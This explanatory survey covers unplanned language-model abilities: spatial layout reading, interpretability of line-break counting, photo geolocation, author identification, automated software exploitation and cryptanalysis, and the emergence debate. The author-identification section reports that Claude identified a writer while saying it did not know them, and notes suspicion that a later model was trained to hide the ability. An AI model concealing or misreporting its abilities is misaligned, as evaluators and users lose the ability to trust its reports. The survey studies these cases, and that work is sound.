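*Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested reading and drawing on the same material. Each item in its dataset, Text2Space, pairs a correct grid of characters with a verbal description of the relative positions of up to eight objects. GPT-4.1 scored 72.5% when it described a grid and 53.6% when it drew one from a description. The other untuned models also did worse at drawing. These scores are not strictly comparable, because a model that describes a grid can choose which relations to mention, while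 a model that draws one has to get them all right.

The way models used the grids is better evidence. GPT-4.1 could use a correct grid but could not reliably draw one. It answered 85.8% of spatial questions correctly from the description alone, 92.8% when it was also given a correct grid, and 83.8% when it had to draw its own grid first.

Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-30B on 4,000 examples of drawing. Its accuracy on questions about descriptions rose from 75.0% to 82.2%, even though it drew nothing while answering. Training it to describe grids did not help with those questions. They conclude that learning to draw improves spatial understanding in general, and the model also improved on three outside benchmarks. On one of them, SpartQA, training on drawing added 43 points, but training on describing grids added 44, so the gain there was not specific to drawing.

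Judging the drawings is also difficult. In *ASCIIBench*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected 5,135 labelled pictures made of characters and found that a common automatic method for comparing images could not tell most of the categories apart. A model may therefore get a low score for drawing because the scoring method cannot recognise a good picture.

Nikitin and Kravchenko (2026) avoided this in *PlanarBench* by setting a task that a program can check exactly. A model receives a list of connections between lettered points, such as A–B and B–C, and has to draw the network in text characters without any lines crossing. They tested 91 model configurations on 199 networks of up to seven points. GPT-5.2 Pro earned 159.5 points out of 199, Gemini 3 Pro 151 and Claude Opus 4.5 144. Claude Sonnet 3.7 earned 39.5 when it answered directly and 95.5 when it could reason at length before answering,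 so an evaluator who tested only direct answers would have missed more than half of the points it could earn.

The number of connections predicted difficulty much better than the number of points did. This may be because each connection constrains where all the others can go, but Nikitin and Kravchenko point out that small independent errors would also produce a similar pattern. A model that draws each line correctly with probability *p* draws a network of *m* lines correctly with probability *p* to the power *m*. At 95% per line, it would succeed 77% of the time with five lines and only 60% of the time with ten. Each model had only one attempt at each network, so the scores don't show whether a model that failed was unable to draw the network or could draw it but not reliably.

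### Newer models and other kinds of grid

The newest models tested in PlanarBench date from December 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Other 2026 tests of recent models show encouraging results, but they measure a slightly different skill from reading text laid out in space.

In *Grid Spatial Understanding*, Sidhu and Hockenmaier (2026) had models follow directions on a grid and work out where objects were relative to a viewer. Gemini 3 Pro made no mistakes in following directions and scored 93 out of 100 on the hardest questions about where objects were. Many smaller models did poorly. However, the prompts gave every position as coordinates, such as (2, 1), so the models had to reason about space but didn't have to find anything on a page.

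Levental (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, gave Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 pictures of 15-by-15 grids and asked them to copy out which cells were filled. When the pictures showed dots and hash signs, Claude and ChatGPT both had F-scores of about 84, and Gemini scored 63. When they showed the same patterns in black and white squares, Claude scored 30, ChatGPT 39 and Gemini 29. On a sample of three grids, printing a 0 or a 1 inside each square restored most of the performance for Claude and Gemini, but not for ChatGPT. These models therefore located cells in a picture much better when characters marked them. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) also compared text and images, using words drawn in characters as a possible test for telling people from bots. Gemini 3 Flash Preview was the best at reading them in both forms.

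Models can also learn to use layouts that ordinary training would rarely include. In *ASCII Art Turns LLMs into VLA Controllers*, Jiang, Xing and colleagues (2026) converted an overhead view of a table into a grid of 96 by 54 characters and trained text-only models to steer a robot arm from it. They report that these models did better than comparable models that saw images at the same resolution. Because the training used thousands of simulated episodes in each of 21 rounds, it is hard to say whether it brought out an existing ability or created one.

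### How Claude 3.5 Haiku knows when a line is full

Test scores show that models keep track of position, but not how. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal workings of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku during a related task, predicting line breaks. A lot of email, code and legal text is wrapped at a fixed width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict where each line will end. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku was predicting line breaks in the right places with high probability.

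In Gurnee and colleagues' example, no line is longer than 50 characters, and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which with the space before it would bring the line to 51, so the model should predict a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits. The correct prediction therefore requires some knowledge of chemistry as well as an estimate of the line's length.

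As a model processes a text, it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token and updates them layer by layer. Each layer has parts called attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Haiku uses them to count the characters since the last line break. Several heads in the first layer each make a rough estimate, based on the number of tokens since the break and an average of about four characters per token, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. The sum of these estimates is much more accurate than any one of them, and heads in the second layer refine it.

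Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku tracks the character count with ten features, or patterns of activation, that each respond to a range of counts. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, for instance, and another between about 45 and 65. The combination of active features, rather than a single number that grows along the line, shows how far along the line the model is. Place cells in the brains of mice work similarly, each firing when the animal is in a particular spot.

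The activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve that lies almost entirely within six dimensions of the model's much larger space. A curve can keep neighbouring counts distinct while all the activations stay about the same size. On a straight line, the 150 counts would either crowd together or need very large activations to keep them apart.

Haiku then detects how close it is to the end of the line. The activations for each line break contain a similar curve for the width of the line that has just ended. Certain attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, rotate one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. When the current line is a little shorter than the previous one, the two match and the head responds strongly. One of these heads responds about the same with 5 characters left as with 17, but Haiku has several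 with different offsets, which together give a precise estimate of the remaining space. The same method works for any line width.

Finally, Haiku compares the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to predict. It represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, like the axes of a graph. A straight boundary then separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

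### Does the model use what a probe can find?

A simple probe could read the character count from Haiku's activations almost perfectly. This shows that the activations contain the count, but not whether the model uses it or what form it takes. The probe treated the count as lying along a straight line and scored well even though the count lies on a curve.

Probes also find only what researchers think to look for. Gurnee and colleagues began with probes and made little progress, because they had not yet thought to separate the current position from the width of the line. They got further with a method that sorts a model's activations into features without researchers specifying them in advance. This produced dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the researchers had to run tests on specially made texts to learn what each one did.

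To test whether Haiku relies on the count, the researchers erased the six dimensions that contain it. The model's predictions became much worse where a line break came next but barely changed elsewhere. In the "aluminum" example, they subtracted the average activations for the true count and added the average for a different one, which changed whether the model predicted a line break. Altering the estimate of the remaining space had similar results. These experiments are much stronger evidence than the probe, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the expected effect.

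Gurnee and colleagues also used their understanding of the mechanism to predict a mistake. Some of the counting heads normally attend to the previous line break, but in records of changes to code they attend to the symbol `@@` instead, which marks a place where a count might restart. When the researchers put `@@` into the "aluminum" example without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it, and the model became much less likely to predict the line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The few that caused serious disruption were mostly symbols from code, and pairs that drew more of the heads' attention away from the line break also tended to disrupt the prediction more. They call these "visual illusions", and the illusions work like the signature tests used in animal research.

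To tell that "tea" is under "D", a model would also need a count of characters since the last line break. However, the experiments above tested line breaks, not answers about columns. A researcher could test whether a model uses the count for columns too by erasing it while the model answers questions about the four shopping lists. If the model does use it, its score should fall towards its score for stripped text.

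### The same skill in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated parts of this work on models with public weights. Using text with 150-character lines, it measured how often each model predicted a line break where one belonged. The rate was 71% to 78% for Gemma 2 models, 63.8% for Pythia-410m, and only 19.7% for GPT-2-XL, which is much larger than Pythia-410m.

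Size clearly does not explain that difference, and T-Tech attributes it mainly to training data. Pythia learned from a collection called the Pile, where Li and colleagues found examples of many different layouts from GitHub and another programming site. GPT-2 learned mostly from web pages. This supports the idea that models learn about layout from code and similar material during pretraining, which the fine-tuning experiments could not address. But the two models also divide text into tokens differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

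Most of the stronger models also had a smooth curve for position in their activations, usually clearest in the third to sixth layers, later than in Haiku. T-Tech did not alter the activations, and probes alone can't show how well a model uses the information they find. A probe explained 74% of the variation in position from Pythia-160m's activations and 72% from Pythia-410m's, yet Pythia-160m predicted only 36.1% of the line breaks, little more than half as many as the larger model.

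### Composing a picture and writing the code

A model may draw badly because it failed to work out a good arrangement or because it failed to express one. In *Autoregressive Mosaics*, Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke (2026) separated these two failures with a benchmark called AM-Bench. They tested eight open models, trained only on text and code, by having them write short programs that drew on a canvas of 24 by 24 cells.

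In the translation task, the prompt gave the position, size and colour of every shape, and the model only had to turn this into code. About 98% of attempts passed. In the layout task, the prompt described a subject and the model had to decide where everything went. Scores on this task varied widely between models, with one of the two AI judges giving GLM-4 32B an average of 3.57 out of 5 and CodeLlama 34B an average of 1.75. CodeLlama had been almost perfect at translation, so its poor pictures were not due to an inability to write the code.

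All eight models, however, scored higher when they drew in SVG, a common format for web graphics, even after the researchers reduced those pictures to the same 24 by 24 grid. The models had probably seen plenty of SVG in training, so those scores may be contaminated. Nedungadi and colleagues had invented their own drawing commands partly to avoid this problem.

They then used probes to find out whether a model has an arrangement ready before it writes any code, as earlier researchers had done to recover the board from Othello-GPT, a model trained on lists of Othello moves. The probes predicted which parts of the canvas a model would fill, and they were more accurate than predictions based only on the words of the prompt. For two models, the researchers separated what each model's drawings shared with other models' drawings from what was particular to that model. The probes explained 55% and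 57% of the variation in the shared part and almost none in the particular part, even though each model's own habits were consistent enough to predict. So before they start, these models seem to represent only the generic arrangement that the prompt implies, such as a house on top of a hill.

To study how models complete a picture, Nedungadi and colleagues interrupted a model's drawing code and added the shape it would have drawn next, either in its original place or in an area that the finished picture would have left empty. GLM-4 32B continued drawing 44% of the time when the shape was in its original place and 85% of the time when it had been moved. For Gemma 2 27B, the figures were 2.5% and 41%. They conclude that the models respond to what is already on the canvas and do not simply carry out a fixed plan.

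The models seem to keep track of the canvas, but it is less clear whether they follow a plan. By the researchers' own reasoning, a model with a fixed plan should treat a misplaced shape as a mistake to correct, and it might keep drawing for that reason. The researchers also changed only the code, not the model's activations. To test whether a model draws from the arrangement that the probes found, someone would have to alter that arrangement inside the model and see whether the picture changes.

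## Which other unplanned abilities have been found, and by whom?

Layout reading is harmless and easy to see, so it attracted little attention. Other abilities that developers did not aim for have surfaced through a company's own tests, a text game, and a journalist's unpublished drafts.

### Early cases

In 2020 OpenAI reported that GPT-3 could pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Given three English words with French translations and then a fourth English word, it could supply the missing translation. This ability was unplanned only in the sense that OpenAI had trained the model just to predict text. OpenAI measured the skill before it released GPT-3 and made it the subject of the paper that announced the model. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many weights as its predecessor, GPT-2, and about 14 times as much training text. Participants in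 the workshop that Tamkin and colleagues summarised found it remarkable that this increase was enough to produce the ability.

The step-by-step arithmetic that users found in GPT-3 was unplanned in all four senses of "never trained or tested for". Researchers turned the technique into a standard method in 2022. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put worked solutions into the prompt, and Takeshi Kojima and colleagues then found that the sentence "Let's think step by step" was enough without them. The sentence raised a later version of GPT-3's score on one set of arithmetic word problems from 17.7% to 78.7%.

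Sometimes researchers suspect an ability and build an experiment to look for it. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Using probes, they could read from its activations which squares were occupied and by which player. When they altered the activations to change a disc, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, so it was using the information. A user could not have noticed this ability, because the model only produced moves.

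In 2024, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested whether models could piece together facts scattered across their training data. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The models could then state that the city was Paris, although no training example named it, and could use this to answer other questions about the city. The models were less reliable when the hidden pattern was complicated. A developer who deletes a dangerous fact from the training data may therefore leave enough indirect evidence for a model to reconstruct it.

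### Locating photographs

In April 2025, ChatGPT users discovered by accident that it could work out where almost any photo was taken, according to PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo* (2025). OpenAI already knew about a weaker form of this ability. In September 2023 it had published *GPT-4V(ision)*, a system card (a report on a model's safety tests) for a version of GPT-4 that accepted images. According to the system card, that model could usually narrow a photo's location only to the city, which made it less likely that anyone could find a person's exact location "via the model alone".

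In 2025, o3 and o4-mini surprised users with their ability to work out where a picture was taken. heise's *ChatGPT can now localize image locations much more precisely* describes how ChatGPT examined sections of a picture closely and then used the details in a web search. OpenAI's announcement covered the new image reasoning but did not explicitly mention finding locations, though OpenAI may have tested for it. The reassuring 2023 finding applied to a model without these tools, which shows how quickly such a result can go out of date.

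Models' measured accuracy in locating photos depends heavily on the type of photo. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, compared 25 models on four sets of images. Accuracy reached 61% on images resembling social media photos, but the models did poorly on generic street scenes. The review *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) cites another team's finding that o3 located privacy-sensitive photos far more accurately than non-experts did.

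In some standard tests of photo geolocation, a system can find the town where a picture was taken by recognising the photographer, if that photographer works mostly in one town. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where or Who?*, found that between 56% and 98% of the test images came from photographers whose other pictures were in the reference data, which specialised systems use for training or look up during the test. When the researchers removed this overlap from two benchmarks, the specialised systems that had ranked first fell to third and fourth, and two general-purpose models with no special training for the task took the top two places. The old rankings had therefore understated the ability of general-purpose models relative to specialised systems.

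### Naming an author

One of journalist Kelsey Piper's private tests for new AI models is to paste in some of her unpublished writing and ask who wrote it. In April 2026, soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, the model named her from 125 words of a draft column, while ChatGPT and Gemini guessed other writers. Opus 4.7 also named her as the author of a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay she wrote 15 years earlier. Piper describes the experiment in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument.

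Piper had turned off the chatbot's memory and used its incognito mode. To check that the model was not identifying her from her account, she had a friend run the tests on another computer and ran them herself through the API, which gives programmers direct access to a model. A reader suggested that Opus 4.7 might instead have learned that Piper's name was a good guess whenever someone asked it to identify an author, because she had played this guessing game with AI models before. When Piper tested messages by a friend who had published little, the model did wrongly name Piper or other members of their circle.

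A little-known writer soon repeated the experiment. *Claude knows who you are* (2026) reports that Claude reliably identified the writer from a text but, when asked directly, said it did not know who they were. By early 2024, people experimenting with the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not fine-tuned into a chatbot, had already found that it could name one prolific online writer from a single comment.

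The best measurements come from Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*. They gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access, no samples of anyone's writing and usually no list of candidates. Their strongest evidence comes from 15,136 peer reviews written by 3,342 reviewers for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the record of who wrote them had ever been published, so a model could not have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time, which it could not have done by habitually guessing one famous name. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, its accuracy rose to 76% when the prompt included the conference's public list of reviewers.

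Desai and colleagues also noticed a possible Clever Hans effect early on. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, quoted the account holder's email address while identifying a text that person had written. The team ran almost all later tests through the API, which kept such details out of the prompt.

It is less clear how much the models rely on style. Among public reviews, Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of those that cited the reviewer's own papers but only 17% of the others. However, when Gemini 4 Argon rewrote the private reviews to disguise their style while keeping the content, its accuracy and Claude Opus 5.5's both fell from about 41% to 15%. Both content and wording seem to help the models identify authors. The models' explanations do not reliably show which mattered more. Piper found many of them nonsensical, such as the claim that she must have written a film review because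 effective altruists love the film.

After Piper's discovery, it became harder to tell what the next model could do. *Claude doesn't know who you are*, a follow-up by the little-known writer, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 refused far more often than Opus 4.7 and never identified the writer when it did guess. Other users had mixed results. Anthropic had given no explanation. Some users suspected that it had trained the model to hide the ability, and others suspected a side effect of other changes or a general decline in the model.

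In the later tests by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused fewer than 2% of texts through the API. Through Claude Code, however, Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with 14 through the API. An evaluator who used only Claude Code could have underestimated the ability.

### Breaking into software

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview's skill at hacking but had not made it a goal of training, according to the company's own account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The skill had grown quickly. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues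 repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

The team then gave the model real software and a prompt that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000. Anthropic employees with no formal security training also asked the model to find a way into a program and had a working attack by the next morning.

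Carlini and colleagues looked for unknown flaws partly because Mythos Preview could not have memorised them. They concentrated on errors in how programs use memory, partly because a standard tool can confirm them. Human experts reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

Outside Anthropic, the AI Security Institute found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when directed to and given network access. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI compared scores from about fifteen benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in developing attacks, the skill that had worried Anthropic most.

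Cheng and colleagues explain that this skill was one of Anthropic's main reasons for limiting access to selected partners. Anthropic also had to decide what to publish, because more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed when it was announced. For some of these flaws, Anthropic published a hash, a short code computed from a document, and promised to release the document later. Anyone can then recompute the hash to check that Anthropic had the finding on the date it claimed.

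### Breaking cryptography

Within about four months of first deploying Mythos Preview internally, Anthropic had found another use for it, in cryptography. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Its security depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had shown that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible, but nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had one that an attacker could find.

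Mythos Preview found an attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK. One copy of the model rejected the key idea as infeasible before a second copy made it work. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected computation needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, but their keys would have to be twice as long to be as secure as their designers had intended. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The supervising researcher was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and gave mostly organisational advice.

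The attack was easy to check because anyone could run it. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) contrasts it with another result Anthropic published at the same time, a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. That attack would take far too much computation to run, so experts have to check the reasoning. Mythos Preview took a week to find it, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

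The AES attack is also an example of an ability that a model does not show by default, and an evaluator who stopped after the first runs would have recorded a failure. At first Mythos Preview would not seriously attempt the problem, and it wrote that "there's nothing easy to find". A researcher replied that models tend to assume the task is impossible and need a lot of prompting. The model then reorganised its search around new ideas and found the attack after a few more messages of encouragement.

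Anthropic told HAWK's designers about their scheme's weakness in June 2026 and published the attack on July 28. The designers included Leo Ducas, who works at Leiden University. The university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) also reported the finding. Nobody relied on HAWK for security yet, so publishing the attack put no users at risk. Anthropic warned that researchers would need to decide what to do if a model broke a system that people were using.

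On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they existed long before the models. The companies told the US government before making the announcement. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said the public faced no immediate threat, and planned to move their own systems to newer standards, which the weaknesses do not affect, by the first half of 2027.

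### How far does "never trained for" hold?

The claim that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack is about the developer's intent, and the model could still have learned relevant skills from its training. To attack a program, a model has to read the code, guess where it might fail, run it and revise the guess. Training on code rewards all of these ordinary programming skills. Carlini and colleagues observe that the improvements that made the model better at fixing flaws also made it better at exploiting them. The model's pretraining text probably also included published accounts of past attacks.

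Mythos Preview found its new attack on HAWK by reviewing the literature, reasoning mathematically and running computational experiments, as a model might for any research problem in mathematics. Here too, the skills were much less new than the attack, so a developer that trains a model to do advanced mathematics should expect it to do some cryptography.

Identifying who wrote a text is even closer to the training objective. A commenter on *Claude doesn't know who you are* pointed out that text on the web often comes with its author's name. To predict that name, a model has to link it to a style and a set of interests, so pretraining directly rewards this ability even if nobody at the company wants it.

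A developer could measure how much a model's abilities depend on such material by training two otherwise identical models and leaving text about security, or authors' names, out of one model's training data. Outsiders cannot do this for the leading models because they do not have the training data. Until someone does, the evidence usually supports at most the claim that nobody aimed for the ability. People also dispute whether developers could have predicted these abilities from the training.

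### Who found what, and when?

| Ability | In what sense unplanned | First known finder | When | What the finder did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from examples (GPT-3) | Not a training target | OpenAI | Before release | Published it |
| Step-by-step arithmetic (GPT-3) | All four senses | Users | Within about two months of release | Discussed it openly |
| Tracking the board (Othello-GPT) | Not a training target, not visible in its output | The researchers who trained it | During the research project | Published it |
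| Joining scattered facts (GPT-4) | Not stated in any training example | Outside researchers | More than a year after release | Published it |
| Locating photos precisely (o3) | More precise than OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 | Users, as far as is public | Soon after release | Shared it widely |
| Naming authors (GPT-4, Opus 4.7) | No known training target or developer test | Users | Soon after release for Opus 4.7 | Warned the public |
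| Attacking software (Mythos Preview) | Not a training target | Anthropic | Before release | Limited access to the model |
| Attacking HAWK and weakened AES (Mythos Preview) | No known training target, and not shown by default for AES | Anthropic | Within three months of limited release | Told HAWK's designers, then published |
| Attacking cryptography in use (unnamed models) | No known training target | Anthropic and OpenAI | Before release | Told the US government and withheld the methods |

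Developers found the abilities in this table that could do the most damage. They had already named hacking and cryptography as areas to test, and they had the budget for long searches. The AES attack took about a billion tokens of output. Outsiders found abilities that cost almost nothing to test but required an unusual idea or unusual material. Piper had private drafts that no model could have seen, and AI Dungeon 2 players were writing dialogue for fun. OpenAI might not have written the same dialogue even with a larger testing budget.

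The finders' disclosure decisions also make sense given what other people could do with the information. Maintainers can fix a flaw in a program, so keeping it secret for a few months protects users. Cryptography already in use takes much longer to replace, which is a reason to withhold the method for longer. But nobody can fix a writer's style, and, as Desai and colleagues note, deleting old posts does not remove them from the weights of existing models. Piper warned the public immediately, which at least let people decide what to write next, but also revealed to anyone who wanted to unmask a critic that the method worked.

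### Cases that never become public

We know about these nine cases because someone found the ability and chose to talk about it, so they are not a random sample. SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026) quotes Piper as saying that she reveals her secret tests only when a model passes them. This keeps the tests out of the training data, but it also means the public doesn't learn how many tests the models still fail. Companies also choose what to announce. If Anthropic and OpenAI had said nothing in December, this list would have one case fewer, and outsiders could not have known it was missing.

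The known cases are also unusually easy to confirm. Piper knows who wrote her drafts, a photographer knows where a picture was taken, and a program's crash is hard to dispute. An ability to give slightly better strategic advice, for example, would be much harder to notice, and even a developer who suspected it might struggle to prove it existed. The AES attack took a month to check, which suggests that the list leaves out abilities whose results are difficult to verify.

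Whether a test reveals the ability also depends on who runs it. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated as most familiar and for none of those by people it rated as completely unfamiliar. A journalist with thousands of published pages was therefore well placed to discover the ability, while an evaluator who had published nothing could have run the same test and concluded that the model lacked it.

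The table's dates are also only the earliest made public. Users got GPT-4 to name a text's author about two years before Piper's article made the ability well known, and someone may have done it earlier without telling anyone. So the table can show that outsiders sometimes find an ability before its developer reports it, but not how often. Estimating that would require developers to publish dated records of what they tested before each release, including tests that found nothing.

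## Why do unplanned abilities appear, and can they be predicted?

Training a model to predict text can teach it skills that nobody specified, but developers have trouble predicting when each skill will appear. They can forecast the loss fairly well, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. Among similar models, it falls smoothly as developers add weights, training text and compute, the total amount of calculation used in training. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. Scores on particular tasks are much less regular, and since 2022 researchers have disagreed about whether some skills really appear suddenly.

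### The case for sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph of scores against compute, the line stays flat near chance and then rises steeply. GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion weights, and only the largest, with 175 billion, could handle four or five digits. In a task that resembles layout reading, models had to work out directions such as north in a small grid world written as text, and only the largest GPT-3 model did better than chance.

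Some prompting techniques also worked only on large models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not beat ordinary prompting until models had roughly 100 billion weights, so an evaluator who tried it on a small model would have had good reason to abandon it.

Failures at one model size also misled people about their cause. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion weights and no major change in architecture.

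### How a scoring rule can create a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. An exact-match test gives credit only if the whole answer is right. As with the lines in a PlanarBench drawing, small errors compound. If an answer has ten tokens and the model has the same independent chance *p* of getting each one right, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p* to the power of ten:

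| Accuracy per token | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

A modest gain in per-token accuracy, from 0.80 to 0.95, lowers the loss from about 0.22 to 0.05 but raises the share of correct answers more than fivefold. At the bottom of the table, a model that gets half its tokens right produces about one correct answer in a thousand, so it would probably score zero on a 100-question test.

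Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models of different sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact scoring produced the familiar jump in performance. When they instead counted the wrong tokens in the same answers, performance improved gradually with size. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest models got more exact answers than chance would produce.

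They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had reported there appeared under two scoring rules. One was exact match, and the other gave full credit on a multiple-choice question if the model gave the right option the highest probability, and no credit otherwise. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because these are also two of the most common ways to score a test. The rescored arithmetic is better evidence because only the scoring changed.

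The formula is an approximation, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, because errors are not independent. If a model's mistakes cluster in a few answers, it could get 80% of tokens right and nearly 80% of whole answers right.

### What the reply leaves standing

A jump caused by the scoring rule can still matter a great deal. Someone who asks for a sum needs every digit to be right, and one wrong token can stop a program from running. A model whose exact score goes from 11% to 60% has become far more useful, or far more dangerous, even if its accuracy per token rose smoothly. By giving partial credit, evaluators can detect a developing skill while the exact score is still near zero.

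Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were flat, but they could not use this to predict the model size at which scores would rise. They also pointed out that scores jumped on classification tasks, which don't require long answers where small errors can add up.

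For multiple-choice questions, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing scoring with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, so lower is better. The jumps they examined in Google's LaMDA models then disappeared. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that a Brier score can improve even when a model has learned nothing about the questions. Suppose each of four options is correct equally often. A model that always puts all its probability on the first option gets an average Brier score of 1.5. One that always spreads its probability evenly gets 0.75, but is no better at telling right options from wrong ones.

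Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) later showed in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that gentler scoring does not solve the problem. They tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely the results on each question followed the amount of compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they considered only how the model divided its probability among the available options, that share fell to 40%.

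Multiple-choice performance is hard to predict because a model chooses the right option only if it assigns every wrong option a lower probability. The probabilities of the wrong options also change as models grow, so a forecaster has to predict those too. Switching to the Brier score did not restore the lost predictability.

### Identical models, different skills

A number called the seed determines a model's random initial weights and the order in which its training examples are shuffled. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so when a larger model has a skill that a smaller one lacks, they cannot tell how much of the difference is due to size and how much to the seed.

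Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from 200 random seeds at each size. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, in a format that made the task easier, and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes they fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly could not. As the models got bigger, the share that succeeded rose gradually. But the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success, so a researcher who trained one model per size would probably have seen a jump.

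The models also needed a minimum size. Those with a single layer never managed the longer sums, even though they were perfect at the lengths they had trained on. This minimum was well below the size at which most seeds succeeded. The scoring rule did not cause the split between the groups, because the split remained when the researchers measured the loss on each answer's worst token.

Training large models hundreds of times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues imitated it with two small open models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, with about 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the models on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 10% of the text, some copies of the smaller model scored near zero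 and others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All copies of the larger model scored around that level or higher. The low-scoring and higher-scoring copies differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer in the right format, so the experiment is weak evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

Models split more clearly on a test of grammar. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 small models from scratch to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule of English and a simpler, wrong one, so the researchers used new sentences to test which rule each model had learned. Most of the six-layer models always followed the correct rule, but some always followed the wrong one.

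If chance affects large models in the same way, a developer who finds that one model lacks a skill cannot assume that another trained by the same recipe will lack it too. The plain-language summary of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* likewise warns against judging a given model size by a single model. The risk is probably greatest for skills that a model is only just big enough to learn, since larger models learn them with nearly every random seed.

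### Learning where to look

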